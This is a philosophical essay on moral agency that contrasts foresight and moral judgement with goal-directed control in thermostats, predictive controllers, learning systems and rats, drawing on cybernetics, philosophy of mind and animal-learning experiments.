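# Moral agency as foreseeing the consequences of one's actions and judging them by moral principles, and how it differs from goal-directed control

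## What a moral agent is, and why a thermostat is not one

Moral agency is the capacity to take right and wrong into account when acting and to be held responsible for what one does. Healthy adults have this capacity, but babies, trees and household appliances do not, even though they can all cause harm. Philosophers have debated what the capacity consists of since antiquity, and the debate now extends to psychology, criminal law and machine ethics, the field concerned with how machines behave towards people.

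According to a common two-part account of moral agency, a moral agent predicts the consequences of its actions and evaluates them against moral principles. These principles are general standards for judging actions, and they bind the agent whatever it wants. For example, a driver about to reverse out of a garage notices a child's bicycle behind the car. She predicts that reversing will crush it, and she holds that it is wrong to wreck other people's things. She can therefore conclude, before she moves the car, that reversing would be wrong.

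The account also seems to explain why nobody blames a thermostat, though the explanation may be too simple. A thermostat acts on an inner state to reach a goal. It compares a room's temperature with a set point, the target value someone has given it, and switches the heating on or off accordingly. It doesn't forecast the consequences of its actions or judge them by moral principles. But engineers can build controllers that forecast, and a programmer can write a moral rule into one. If foresight and moral principles were enough for moral agency, adding that code to a heating system would make it a moral agent.

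The evolutionary biologist Francisco Ayala (2010) gives a similar account in *The Difference of Being Human*. He says ethical behaviour requires three abilities: anticipating the consequences of one's own actions, making value judgements, and choosing between courses of action. He considers the first the most fundamental. He argues that pulling a trigger only becomes a moral action because the person pulling it foresees that the bullet will strike and kill.

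Ayala's second condition is weaker than the two-part account, which requires judging by a moral standard. He defines a value judgement as any perception of one thing as more desirable than another, and he includes economic and gastronomic values, so preferring soup to salad counts. His third condition adds a requirement that the two-part account lacks. A doctor can foresee the consequences of blood circulation, but circulation is not a moral action because no one can consciously control it.

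Ayala also says that his model does not imply consequentialism, the family of theories on which the value of an act's consequences determines whether it is right. In his view, moral agents must foresee consequences, but they may judge an act by something other than how much good it does. For example, a person may foresee that a lie will make everybody happier and still judge it wrong.

### An infant, a dog and an adult

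An agent is something that acts, rather than something that only has things happen in it or to it. The philosopher Kenneth Einar Himma counts people and dogs as agents but not trees, because a tree's growing leaves is not an act. A moral agent is an agent that can act for moral reasons and that others can hold to moral standards. A moral patient is a being whose interests count morally, whether or not it is a moral agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* explains that there is a reason to spare such a being pain for its own sake, regardless of the consequences for anyone else. Someone is morally responsible for an action if it is fitting to praise or blame them for it.

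An infant who grabs a pair of glasses and snaps them has acted and caused the damage, but blaming the infant would be inappropriate. The infant is still a moral patient, and most people give infants the same full moral status as adults, although philosophers have found it very hard to justify this without giving most animals that status too.

The age at which a child becomes a moral agent depends on what moral agency requires. Nailer (2022), in *Moral Agency*, gives a basic account and a stricter one. The basic account requires only that the child can have desires about other people's mental states, such as wanting someone to stop being sad, and he tentatively suggests this begins at around 18 months. The stricter account requires the child to guide its behaviour by moral reasons, which lets people justify their actions and improve their characters. This begins no earlier than about three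 and a half years. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, considers toddlers agents but not moral agents, because they lack moral concepts. Nailer and Semler could agree about what any toddler can do and still disagree about what moral agency requires.

The dog is a harder case. It acts, and on most views it is a moral patient. Ayala denies that it has even a rudimentary morality, arguing that all three of his conditions depend on an intelligence found only in humans. *The Mental Homologies of Mammals* argues that mammals learn the rules of their group, that pets learn the rules of the household, and that they choose whether to comply. It therefore classes them as moral agents, responsible for their actions as children are. That inference is hasty, because a dog that keeps off the sofa may have learned only which acts bring a scolding. Ayala similarly attributes the guilty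 look of a punished dog to training or inherited behaviour. But his denial that dogs have any morality is no stronger than his general claim about animal intelligence.

The philosopher Mark Rowlands describes an intermediate category, the moral subject, which can act from moral motives such as compassion or malice without the concepts it would need to be responsible for what it does. *Animal Morality* (Monsó, Benz-Schwarzburg and Bremhorst, 2018) adopts this view as a working assumption and cites reports that dogs offer what looks like consolation to others in distress and balk at unequal treatment. If Rowlands is right, a dog may to some extent have the first part of moral agency, acting for moral reasons, but not the second, answering to moral standards. It would then be a moral subject and a moral patient, but not a moral agent in the sense adopted above.

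An ordinary adult is an agent, a moral agent and a moral patient, but she may not be responsible for a given act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that she had no reason to expect. She caused the explosion and has all the general capacities of a moral agent, yet it is doubtful that she deserves blame. Moral agency is a lasting capacity, while responsibility attaches to particular exercises of it. The example also supports the two-part account, because her excuse is that she could not have been expected to foresee the result.

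### Rival definitions

Writers define "moral agent" differently, and Semler compares several of their definitions. Vinit Haksar describes moral agents as "those expected to meet the demands of morality" and adds that they are accountable, have duties and are open to praise and blame. Semler objects that an entity could have some of these features without the others, and that Haksar does not settle which of them matter. Gary Watson defines moral agents as those who can, to a significant extent, "act effectively and ...". Semler defines a moral agent as a genuine source of moral action, roughly an entity that can act from moral reasons and be morally responsible for what it does.

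The sense used here is close to Semler's. It counts bad people as moral agents more clearly than a definition by competence does. A swindler who understands why fraud is wrong and commits it anyway is a moral agent, which is why we can blame him.

Some definitions are much looser. *Digital me ontology and ethics* (2020) summarises Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders's criteria, which require an agent to interact with its environment, to be able to change itself without an immediate outside influence, and to be able to alter how it changes itself in the light of experience. Semler calls such accounts highly revisionary. Much adaptive software might meet these criteria. An ordinary thermostat would not, because although it interacts with the room, it cannot change how it switches.

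### Himma's list of conditions

Himma tries to state what he regards as the standard view. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, quote his definition, on which something is a moral agent if and only if it meets four conditions:

1. It is an agent, which for Himma means that it can have intentional mental states (states that are about something, as beliefs and desires are) capable of producing actions.
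2. It can make free choices.
3. It can deliberate about what it ought to do.
4. It can understand moral rules and apply them correctly in paradigm cases, the clear cases that anyone who grasps the rule should get right.

The two-part account assumes the first condition, since only an agent has actions whose consequences it could predict. It does not specify which inner states an agent needs.

The two-part account leaves out free choice. Himma describes a person injected with a drug that makes him uncontrollably angry, so that he does not freely choose what he does next. Such a person might still foresee that he is about to hit someone and judge it wrong. A defender of the two-part account could fill this gap by adding Ayala's third condition, choice.

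The third condition holds only in a narrower form. A person can decide what she ought to do by predicting outcomes and evaluating them, but she can also ask whether she made a promise and act on the answer with little thought about the consequences.

The two-part account keeps the fourth condition's requirement that an agent apply rules but leaves out the requirement of understanding. Himma divides this condition into four abilities. An agent must have moral concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible"; grasp basic principles, such as that it is wrong to harm people intentionally without justification; pick out the facts that make one rule relevant and another irrelevant; and apply the rule to clear cases, such as recognizing that setting fire to a person falls under the rule against murder. A machine that checks its forecasts against a stored list of prohibitions does something like the last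 two, but it is much less clear whether it has the first two. As worded, the two-part account doesn't require the first two, or require the agent to get clear cases right.

Prediction, for its part, does not appear on Himma's list as a separate condition. He comes near it with the third of those abilities, where his example, like Ayala's, is a gun. Pointing a loaded gun at someone's head and pulling the trigger falls under a rule against harming people because of what the bullet will do, and a person who could not foresee that would not see why the rule applied. (Himma also argues that every one of his conditions presupposes consciousness, a claim that Semler rejects.)

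### How far short the thermostat falls

If agency requires beliefs and desires, the thermostat fails Himma's first condition. Recent writers who don't mention beliefs reach a similar conclusion. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), which proposes a scheme for classifying systems that act on people's behalf, places the thermostat among "delegated systems" rather than "delegated agents" because it has little more than a set point and does not appraise whether events are significant. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) allows that a thermostat may be "agent-like" in a broad, metaphorical sense, but reserves the agency of everyday deliberation for something that can model the world, compare the consequences of alternative actions and select the option that best advances its goals.

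The argument that a thermostat is not a moral agent should not depend entirely on denying that it is an agent. Semler mentions minimal views on which bacteria and simple learning programs are agents because their behaviour tends towards goals or norms, and someone who accepts those views may see little reason to exclude the thermostat. But even if it is an agent in this minimal sense, it does not predict what its switching will do. Its set point is also only a target, which governs it until someone turns the dial, whereas a moral principle is supposed to bind regardless of what anyone has set or wants.

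A goal-based agent is a harder case than a thermostat. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* takes this category from the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, and illustrates it with a robot taxi that compares routes through a city until it finds one that reaches the destination by a certain time. The taxi predicts and evaluates outcomes, but it has no moral standard for evaluating them. Suppose its makers add one, such as a rule against taking any route on which it forecasts a serious risk to pedestrians. The taxi now satisfies the two-part account, read literally, but it is doubtful that the added rule makes it open to blame.

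### Five parts and a cold night

That doubt could have several sources, and examining the account's five parts helps to find the right one. The account states two of these parts and needs or assumes the other three.

The first part of moral agency is the agent's inner states. According to *Digital me ontology and ethics*, the philosopher Deborah Johnson requires a moral agent to have desires, beliefs and other intentional states that together make up a reason to act. A thermostat's temperature reading and set point may or may not be a simple version of such states. The second and third parts are predicting the consequences of actions and evaluating them by moral principles. The fourth is the link from judgement to action. A spectator could predict and judge without acting any differently, and Ayala holds that the moral sense consists in judging actions, not in carrying them out. Semler, by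 contrast, requires that a moral agent be able to change its decisions when the reasons change. The fifth part is understanding the principles and accepting them as one's own. Semler imagines someone who recognises moral reasons, weighs them and acts accordingly, perhaps by following a moral rulebook, without understanding why any of it is right. Even someone who did understand the rulebook might not accept its principles as their own.

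An invented example shows the parts at work. On a cold night a controller heats one flat in a building with a shared boiler. A frail neighbour lives in the flat below, and whatever heat the controller draws affects what is left for her. It has three options:

- Option A holds the flat at 20 °C and lets the neighbour's fall to 12 °C.
- Option B holds both flats at 17 °C.
- Option C holds both at 20 °C by burning reserve fuel that the owner promised another tenant to leave alone.

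A controller that measures only the temperature of its own flat cannot distinguish A from C. One that forecast both temperatures could predict A's effect on the neighbour, but it would still need a standard by which 12 °C in her flat counts against A. If only the two temperatures mattered, C would be at least as good as A or B for everyone in the two flats. The case against C depends on the promise to the other tenant.

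## How a thermostat pursues a goal, and what its inner state does

An ordinary thermostat is the simplest controller for the flat in that example. Its measuring, comparing and switching form a feedback loop, because the heating changes the temperature and the next reading determines whether the heating stays on.

A thermostat uses negative feedback, which counteracts departures from the set point. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a history of such devices, gives the example of a toilet tank. After a flush, a float sinks with the water and opens a valve, and the incoming water lifts the float until the valve closes. Positive feedback makes departures grow. A microphone too close to its loudspeaker howls because the amplifier keeps amplifying its own output.

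Suppose that the set point is 20 °C and that it is 0 °C outside. Every hour the room loses a tenth of the difference between its own temperature and the outside temperature, and the heater adds 3 degrees if it is on:

T(next) = T + 0.1 × (T(outside) − T) + 3u

Here u is 1 when the heater is on and 0 when it is off. The thermostat switches the heater on below 19.5 °C and off above 20.5 °C, and between those temperatures it leaves the heater as it is. Starting at 20.0 °C with the heater off, the room goes through these temperatures:

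| Hour | Reading (°C) | What the thermostat does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | leaves the heater off |
| 1 | 18.0 | switches it on |
| 2 | 19.2 | leaves it on |
| 3 | 20.3 | leaves it on |
| 4 | 21.3 | switches it off |
| 5 | 19.1 | switches it on |

The room overshoots at hour 4 because the thermostat responds only to the current reading. Unlike some controllers, it does not predict at hour 3 that another hour of heating will take the room past 20.5 °C. If the weather stays the same, the readings settle into a three-hour cycle of about 18.9, 20.0 and 21.0 °C, with the heater on for two hours in every three.

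A timer that ran the heater for two hours in three would give the same average temperature without measuring anything. But if the temperature outside fell to −5 °C, the room with the timer would average only 15 °C. The thermostat would run the heater for four or five hours at a stretch, keeping the hourly readings between about 18 and 21 °C. The main reason for saying that the thermostat has a goal is that it reaches roughly the same result by varying the amount of heating.

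The thermostat's inner state consists of the temperature reading, the set point and whether the heater is on or off. The heater's on/off state works as a very small memory. At 20.3 °C the heater stays on if it was on and stays off if it was off, so the reading alone doesn't determine whether it runs.

An old mechanical thermostat relies mainly on a strip of two metals bonded together. The metals expand and contract by different amounts, so the strip bends as the room cools, until it touches a contact and completes the heater's circuit. Turning the dial changes how far the strip must bend. The device compares the room's temperature with the setting through the gap between the strip and the contact, without calculating the difference between two numbers.

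### A definition of purpose that machines can meet

Whether a thermostat pursues a goal depends on what counts as having one. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) proposed a definition that some machines could meet. The three helped to found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. They defined behaviour as any change in an object with respect to its surroundings, and classified it by how the object's outputs relate to its inputs. They deliberately left out what the object is made of and how it works inside.

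They first divided behaviour into active and passive. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy for it. A thrown stone's flight and a bird's soaring are passive, because the energy comes from outside. A heating system is active, because its fuel supplies the heat and the cold only prompts it to run.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" calls active behaviour purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed towards a goal, and random otherwise. It defines a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. Not all machines behave purposefully by this definition. A clock serves its owner's purpose and runs in an orderly way, but its movement isn't directed towards any final condition, while the movement of a target-seeking torpedo is. The definition suits a pursuer like the torpedo better than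 a regulator like the thermostat, which has no target to reach and has to keep working once the room is warm, but it can stretch to cover both.

Purposeful behaviour may or may not use feedback while it is under way. A frog's strike at a fly is probably too quick for the frog's eyes to correct it, whereas a torpedo corrects its course until it hits. Rosenblueth and colleagues reserved the word "teleological", traditionally used of things explained by their ends, for purposeful behaviour controlled by negative feedback. This definition removed an old objection to teleology, that it makes a future event cause a present one. The thermostat switches the heater on because the room is too cold now, not because the room will be warm an hour later.

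They also used feedback to explain a symptom of damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement. A machine that steers towards a moving light may overshoot, correct too strongly and swing ever more widely until it misses. Similarly, when a patient with this damage lifts a glass of water to drink, the hand swings more and more as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. The authors suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control feedback in purposeful movement. The example is a good reason to describe animals and machines in the same terms, at least when explaining how they control their movements.

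Their last division separates predictive from non-predictive feedback behaviour. An amoeba follows the source that attracts it, but a cat runs towards the place where the mouse is going to be. The cat's prediction is first-order, because it extrapolates only the mouse's path. Throwing a stone at a moving target requires second-order prediction, because the thrower must foresee the paths of both the target and the stone, and shooting with a bow requires a higher order still. The authors speculated that other mammals may be limited to low orders of prediction, while humans can manage quite high ones.

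Under this scheme, the thermostat's behaviour is active, purposeful and controlled by feedback, but not predictive. The cat's behaviour is predictive, but the cat doesn't have to predict anything that it will itself bring about. The stone-thrower does, because the stone's path is a consequence of the throw. The two-part account therefore requires prediction more like the stone-thrower's than the cat's.

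### The objection from unknown goals

The philosopher Richard Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, attacked the definitions one by one. He pointed out that a perfectly static object would exhibit "behaviour" if the things around it moved, and that the three authors had never defined "correlation". Rosenblueth and Wiener (1950) replied in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*. They listed his other targets, including their statement that a system may reach a final condition, and complained that he seemed to object to almost everything in the original paper.

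The static object is a small problem, because the restriction to active behaviour excludes it from having purposes. Explaining how an observer identifies an object's goal is much harder. Taylor suspected that nobody could identify the goal of an inanimate process without tacitly bringing in human purposes. The thermostat shows why this worry is reasonable. If the temperature outside fell to −20 °C, the heater would run constantly and the room would settle at 10 °C. The room would have reached its final condition, but the thermostat would have failed to reach its goal.

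A defender of the cyberneticians can answer that we find the goal by disturbing the system. The heater runs longer if someone opens a window and less if someone lights a stove. The system corrects departures from 20 °C whenever it can. It also burns fuel every day, but it doesn't correct its fuel use when a change in the weather makes it burn more than usual, so burning a certain amount of fuel isn't its goal. This test doesn't depend on what the owner wants. It goes beyond the 1943 definition, because it considers what the system would do in various conditions and not only where it ends up.

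Taylor held that purposeful behaviour comes from a desire for something and a belief, perhaps a tacit one, that the behaviour will help to bring it about. On this view, someone who searches a drawer for keys that are in the car has a purpose because she wants the keys and believes they may be in the drawer, even though it contains no keys for her to reach any "correlation" with. If Taylor is right, a thermostat can have a purpose only if it has desires and beliefs.

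### Two cars with the same purpose

Rosenblueth and Wiener defended their approach with an example quoted in *The Engineering of Purpose*. A car follows a man along a road with the clear purpose of running him down. They asked what important difference it would make to our analysis of the car's behaviour if a mechanism with artificial sense organs steered it instead of a human driver, and they evidently expected the answer "none". Each car registers where the man is, turns towards him and corrects its course when he dodges, and the test of disturbing the system would give the same result for both.

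If both cars hit him, the human driver is open to blame but the steering mechanism isn't, although whoever built it for this purpose or set it on the man may well be. So two systems can share a purpose, in the cyberneticians' sense, even when it is fitting to blame only one of them. Their analysis could not have shown this difference, because it leaves out how the object works inside. The driver can understand that she is about to kill someone and that this would be wrong, and she can brake for that reason, whereas the mechanism, as described, only keeps closing the distance.

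Purpose still matters to blame. It is usually worse to run a man down deliberately than to hit him by accident, and the car's tracks may help a court tell which happened. But the tracks can mislead, because a driver who wanted to return the man's wallet might follow him through the same turns until the last few metres. What she intended depends on what she wanted and believed, and her movements are only evidence of that.

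### Whether a thermostat has beliefs

The computer scientist John McCarthy argued in 1979 that we can legitimately say thermostats have beliefs. He matched each state of a machine with the sentences we count it as believing in that state. For a simple thermostat he needed only three: the room is too cold, the room is too hot, and the room is OK. He also gave it the goal that the room should be OK. In the example above, the thermostat would believe that the room is too cold at 18.0 °C, OK at 20.3 °C and too hot at 21.3 °C.

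McCarthy set conditions for matching a machine's states with sentences that express its beliefs. The beliefs should be consistent, they should change sensibly as new observations come in, and the machine should mostly do what it believes will achieve its goals. The set of beliefs should also be no larger than we need to account for what the machine does, which excludes stones, since beliefs would explain nothing about them. McCarthy also remarked that it is hard to ascribe beliefs or goals to cars, even though they are more complex than thermostats, so complexity isn't the test.

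He conceded that nobody needs to mention beliefs to understand a thermostat, and that he was partly trying to provoke people who thought such talk was sloppy. But he saw some benefits. Thermostats measure temperature by many different mechanisms, and the same three beliefs describe all of them. Talking about beliefs also helps in tracing faults. When the upstairs of his house overheated, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was too cold or whether the one on the furnace was mistaken about the water. Neither was mistaken, because the cause was a stuck valve.

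McCarthy's thermostat has no beliefs about the weather, its own beliefs, or even whether the heating is on. He also did not think it understands the concept "too cold", because those words belong to our language, not the thermostat's. So even by his generous standard, a thermostat has nothing like the grasp of moral concepts that Himma requires of a moral agent.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett takes a similar approach. He distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics to its parts. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as designed, as most people do with an alarm clock. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. For Dennett, having beliefs means being a system whose behaviour we can reliably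 predict from the intentional stance. The stance must also let us predict something we couldn't predict without it. A lectern doesn't qualify, because we already know that it will stay where it is without supposing that it wants to.

Dennett puts thermostats at the bottom of the scale. Their supposed beliefs are hardly about temperature, since the same mechanism with different attachments could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. If we gave a thermostat more ways of sensing the room and acting on it, fewer of these other interpretations would fit. He thinks no sharp line separates the simple thermostat from a system that really represents the world.

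The philosopher John Searle considers all this a mistake. In *Can Computers Think* he calls McCarthy's remark about thermostats his favourite exaggerated claim about computers, and he recalls asking McCarthy which beliefs his thermostat had, to which McCarthy replied with the three. Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, argues that real beliefs have a content that can be true or false, and that they may be strong or weak, nervous or secure. In his view, the piece of metal on the wall isn't even a candidate for having them. We say that it "perceives" the cold only because we extend to our tools a way of talking that is literally true of us. For Searle, the study of the mind begins from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so a theory that doesn't distinguish the two fails from the start. He attributes the intentionality of humans and animals, the fact that their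 mental states are about things, to causal features of their brains, and he holds that running a program is never enough to produce it.

McCarthy replied that Searle had misunderstood him. He ascribed beliefs only where this best expresses what somebody knows about a system, and he wasn't claiming that telephones and light switches have them. A child learns something useful from hearing that a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is hot.

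The candle example is weaker than McCarthy suggests, because the child could learn just as much from hearing that the thermostat responds to the air next to it. Searle's standard is also odd in places. He accepts that animals have mental states, but a dog's belief that its bowl is empty is probably never nervous or secure in any interesting way. The two men are partly answering different questions, since McCarthy asks when it is useful to speak of beliefs and Searle asks which mental states a system has, however we describe it. Neither says whether the content of a thermostat's state, as opposed to its shape or voltage, explains anything the thermostat does.

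### When a state's content explains what it does

The philosopher Fred Dretske offers a way to find out by separating two questions we can ask about any movement. The first is why the heater came on at hour 1. It came on because the room had cooled to 18.0 °C, which Dretske calls the triggering cause. The second is why cooling switches on the heater rather than, for example, opening the garage door. It does so because an electrician connected the metal strip to the heater. Dretske calls this the structuring cause, because it explains why the system is wired so that this state causes that movement.

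The strip's curvature indicates the temperature, in the sense that it varies reliably with it. This helps explain why the strip controls the heater, but only because the electrician knew what the strip indicates and chose it to keep the room warm. These were her reasons for the wiring, and the strip has none of its own. If she had mistakenly connected a strip that responds to humidity, it would have controlled the heater just as firmly.

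Dretske thinks that learning can connect an inner state to behavior without an electrician. Suppose a bird eats a monarch butterfly, which is toxic, gets violently sick, and avoids monarchs from then on. A state in the bird's brain indicates that a monarch is in front of it. At first this state did nothing to keep the bird away, but it came to do so because eating what it indicated made the bird sick. Nobody with beliefs about butterflies had to make the connection. What the state indicates now explains, through the bird's own history, why the state makes the bird turn away. Dretske holds that a state with this kind of history can be a reason for what the bird does.

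The bird's inner state has also acquired the function of indicating monarchs, and it can indicate them wrongly. The bird will avoid a viceroy, a different butterfly with very similar wings, because it mistakes it for a monarch. The state therefore counts as a representation in the full sense, an inner state that stands for something and can be wrong about it. A bimetal strip above a candle is wrong only relative to the function people have given it.

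A drawback of Dretske's emphasis on individual learning is that it leads him to treat an inherited reflex much like the thermostat's wiring. Natural selection explains why animals with such a reflex exist, but the individual animal's own experience did nothing to set it up. Other philosophers, such as Ruth Millikan, think that evolutionary history can determine what an animal's states represent. On their view, many animals that learn very little still represent things. But they don't have to say that the thermostat's bimetal strip represents anything, because its function comes from its makers.

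### A thermostat that learns its owner's schedule

If learning makes the difference, some thermostats may belong in the same category as the bird. For example, a thermostat might keep a flat at 15 °C overnight, and the owner might get up at six every weekday morning and turn the dial to 20 °C. The thermostat counts how often this happens at each hour of the week, and when the count for an hour is high enough, it begins to raise the set point at that hour. After two weeks, the flat starts to warm up at six without anyone touching the dial.

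This resembles the bird's case. At first, the device's clock state for "six on a weekday" had no effect on the heating. It now turns the heating up because, in this flat, it coincided with the owner's wanting warmth. The engineer who wrote the program knew nothing about this owner's habits, and the same clock state would have no such effect in a night worker's flat. The learned state can also be wrong, as when the owner goes on holiday and the device heats an empty flat.

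Dretske doesn't require a learner to design its own way of learning. The bird didn't choose to learn from being sick, so it doesn't matter that an engineer decided the thermostat should learn from turns of the dial. A stronger objection is that sickness is bad for the bird, while a cold flat isn't bad for the thermostat. In Dretske's theory, a creature's reasons include its desires as well as its beliefs, and its desires depend on what works as a reward for it. A turn of the dial changes what the device will do later, as a reward would, but it seems a stretch to say that the device wants anything. There is therefore a good case that the learning thermostat has something like a belief, but a much weaker case that it has a desire.

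Copying creates another difficulty for Dretske's view. Suppose the owner buys a second thermostat and copies the first one's memory into it. On its first morning the copy turns up the heating at six, as the original does, although it has never learned anything. Dretske's view seems to imply that the original has a reason and the copy doesn't, even though the two are now the same inside. Some philosophers take such cases as proof that history can't matter so much. Dretske's defenders can reply that the question was always why the state causes the heating, which is a question about history. They might add that the copy's wiring also results from the original's first two weeks of mornings, so it inherits the original's reason along with its memory.

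The learned state concerns only when the owner wants warmth, so even if it is a reason in Dretske's sense, it isn't a moral reason. In the building with the shared boiler, heating the flat at six might leave less heat for the frail neighbour downstairs. She can't adjust the dial, so the counts the thermostat learns from will stay the same however cold her flat gets.

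## Predicting the consequences of one's own actions

The thermostat that learned its owner's schedule turns up the heat at six because its owner used to turn the dial then. It doesn't compute how the heating will affect the flat. That would require a forward model, the part of a system that computes what would follow if the system took a given action. In the earlier room example, the equation for the next hour's temperature can serve as a forward model, because it uses the current temperature and whether the heating is on or off to calculate the temperature an hour later.

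Engineers call the standard way of using such a model "model predictive control". The controller lists the possible sequences of actions over some period, computes the outcome of each and gives each outcome a score. It then takes only the first step of the best sequence, measures the temperature again and repeats the procedure. No model is exactly right, so a fresh reading every hour keeps small errors from building up.

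Suppose the room is at 20.0 °C, it is 0 °C outside and the heater is off. The controller predicts the room's temperature at the end of each of the next two hours and adds up the squared differences from 20 °C, so a lower total is better.

| Plan | After 1 hour (°C) | After 2 hours (°C) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| off, off | 18.0 | 16.2 | 4.00 + 14.44 = 18.44 |
| off, on | 18.0 | 19.2 | 4.00 + 0.64 = 4.64 |
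| on, off | 21.0 | 18.9 | 1.00 + 1.21 = 2.21 |
| on, on | 21.0 | 21.9 | 1.00 + 3.61 = 4.61 |

The best plan is to heat for an hour and then stop, so the controller switches the heater on now. Given the same reading, the thermostat waits and lets the room fall to 18.0 °C. Over the first four hours, the controller's squared errors total about 3.2, compared with 6.3 for the thermostat.

After that the advantage disappears. In steady weather the controller settles into the same three-hour cycle as the thermostat, so someone watching only the heater couldn't tell which one was predicting. To find out, they would have to change something and see what happens.

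This controller predicts the consequences of its own actions and ranks them, but nobody would call it a moral agent. One reason is that the score it uses to rank them isn't a moral standard. Another is that its predictions are too narrow. Its equation has no term for the frail neighbour's flat, so even a prediction a hundred hours ahead wouldn't include her flat being at 12 °C. An engineer could add a second equation for her flat, and some robots already simulate whether a person is about to come to harm. But someone would still have to decide to include her, whereas a human tenant can work out for herself that the shared boiler connects the two flats. The promise about the reserve fuel is even harder to include. A model that tracked the fuel would predict the tank emptying, but it wouldn't predict that this would break a promise unless someone had added the promise too.

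### Learned values and planning

Looking ahead takes a lot of computation. With one on-or-off choice per hour, there are four plans to compare for two hours, but almost 17 million for 24 hours. An agent can also choose well with less computation by remembering how well each action has turned out before. Machine learning researchers call this model-free learning. They use the term model-based learning for planning with a forward model that the learner has built from experience.

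A model-free learner stores a value Q for each action a in each situation s, and adjusts it after every attempt:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward that followed, and Q(s′, a′) is the stored value of the action that the learner takes in the next situation. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much a single experience changes the stored value. Because the value of the next action counts in the same way as a reward, value gradually spreads backwards, first to the last step before the food and then to the step before that. But the learner never stores what any of these steps leads to.

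A model-based learner works out the value of an action from its possible results:

Value(s, a) = sum over all s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to situation s′, and V(s′) is how good that situation is.

Suppose pressing a lever gives a rat a food pellet half of the time, and a pellet is worth 10. Both methods give a press a value of about 5. Now suppose the rat comes to find the pellets disgusting, so a pellet is worth −4. The second formula immediately gives −2. The stored value is still 5, and it will fall only as the rat presses the lever and gets pellets. With α at 0.1, the first pellet lowers it to 4.1.

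### Testing a rat for foresight

Psychologists can test whether an animal acts because of what it expects. They call an action goal-directed if it changes when its outcome loses value or no longer depends on the action. This notion of outcome-sensitive action is more demanding than goal-directed control in engineering.

Adams and Dickinson (1981) reported the first such test in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets and also received a second food whether or not they pressed. The experimenters then gave one group an aversion to the pellets and a control group an aversion to the free food, using injections of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005, *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*). When the rats could press the lever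 again, it no longer produced food. In two experiments, the rats with an aversion to the pellets pressed less than the control rats. Later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong, so illness alone can't explain the difference.

The lever must give no food in the final test, because if it delivered pellets, a model-free rat would also stop pressing after a few disgusting mouthfuls. *Stimulus control of habits* reports the pattern that stored values would produce. Its rats had learned to press different levers in response to different signals. When the levers gave no food, rats with an aversion to the sucrose pellets pressed about as much as rats without one. Once pressing produced pellets again, the rats with the aversion pressed less.

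Experimenters still use the test, often comparing each rat with itself. In *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices*, the rats went through five two-day cycles in which lithium chloride followed one food and harmless saline followed the other. The food paired with lithium chloride was pellets for half the rats and a sucrose solution for the other half.

A rat can foresee an outcome without knowing how bad it is. Balleine and colleagues trained 16 thirsty rats to pull a chain and press a lever, in sequence, to obtain sucrose. Half received lithium chloride, which causes illness, immediately after their one session with sucrose. The other half received it six hours later, too late to connect the illness with the taste. The next day, the immediate group performed less of the second action, the one closest to the reward, than the delayed group, but no less of the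 first. In a second experiment, all the rats became ill immediately, and half of them tasted the sucrose again before the test. Those rats also performed less of the first action. Balleine and colleagues conclude that a rat's more distant actions depend on the value it has learned from experiencing the outcome. If they are right, a rat can correctly predict that its actions will produce sucrose and keep working for it because it hasn't yet found out that it now dislikes the taste.

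Long training can apparently remove the effect of devaluation. Adams found in 1982 that rats that had earned 100 rewards pressed less after the food lost its value, while rats that had earned 500 kept pressing as before. Dickinson later proposed that a rat pressing at a constant high rate no longer experiences what happens when it doesn't press, and so loses track of the connection between pressing and food. The change from deliberate action to habit doesn't always occur, though many textbooks treat it as a general rule. In *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules* (2021), Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues rewarded rats according to how many times they pressed, and the rats' sensitivity to the outcome seemed to grow with training.

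A second test leaves the value of the food alone and breaks its dependence on the action. Psychologists call this contingency degradation. They measure the dependence as the difference between two probabilities:

ΔP = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action)

In an experiment of this kind that Lynn Hammond reported in 1980, thirsty rats had a 5% chance of water in any second in which they pressed a lever, and no chance otherwise, so ΔP was 0.05. When Hammond also gave them a 5% chance in the seconds without a press, ΔP fell to zero. Pressing was as likely to produce water as before, but the rats pressed much less. This is hard to explain if rats just repeat actions that were followed by reward. But it isn't conclusive evidence of a forward model, because free water also gives rats other things to do, such as drinking.

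Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson combined the two tests in 1990 into criteria for saying that an animal acts on a belief and a desire. The action must depend on whether it really causes the outcome, which is evidence of a belief, and on how much the animal currently values the outcome, which is evidence of a desire. Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff criticised this approach, and Heyes and Dickinson replied in *Folk psychology won't go away* (1995) that they had never supposed a single experiment could refute a claim about an animal's mind. They had stressed the practical value of their criteria rather than any logical force.

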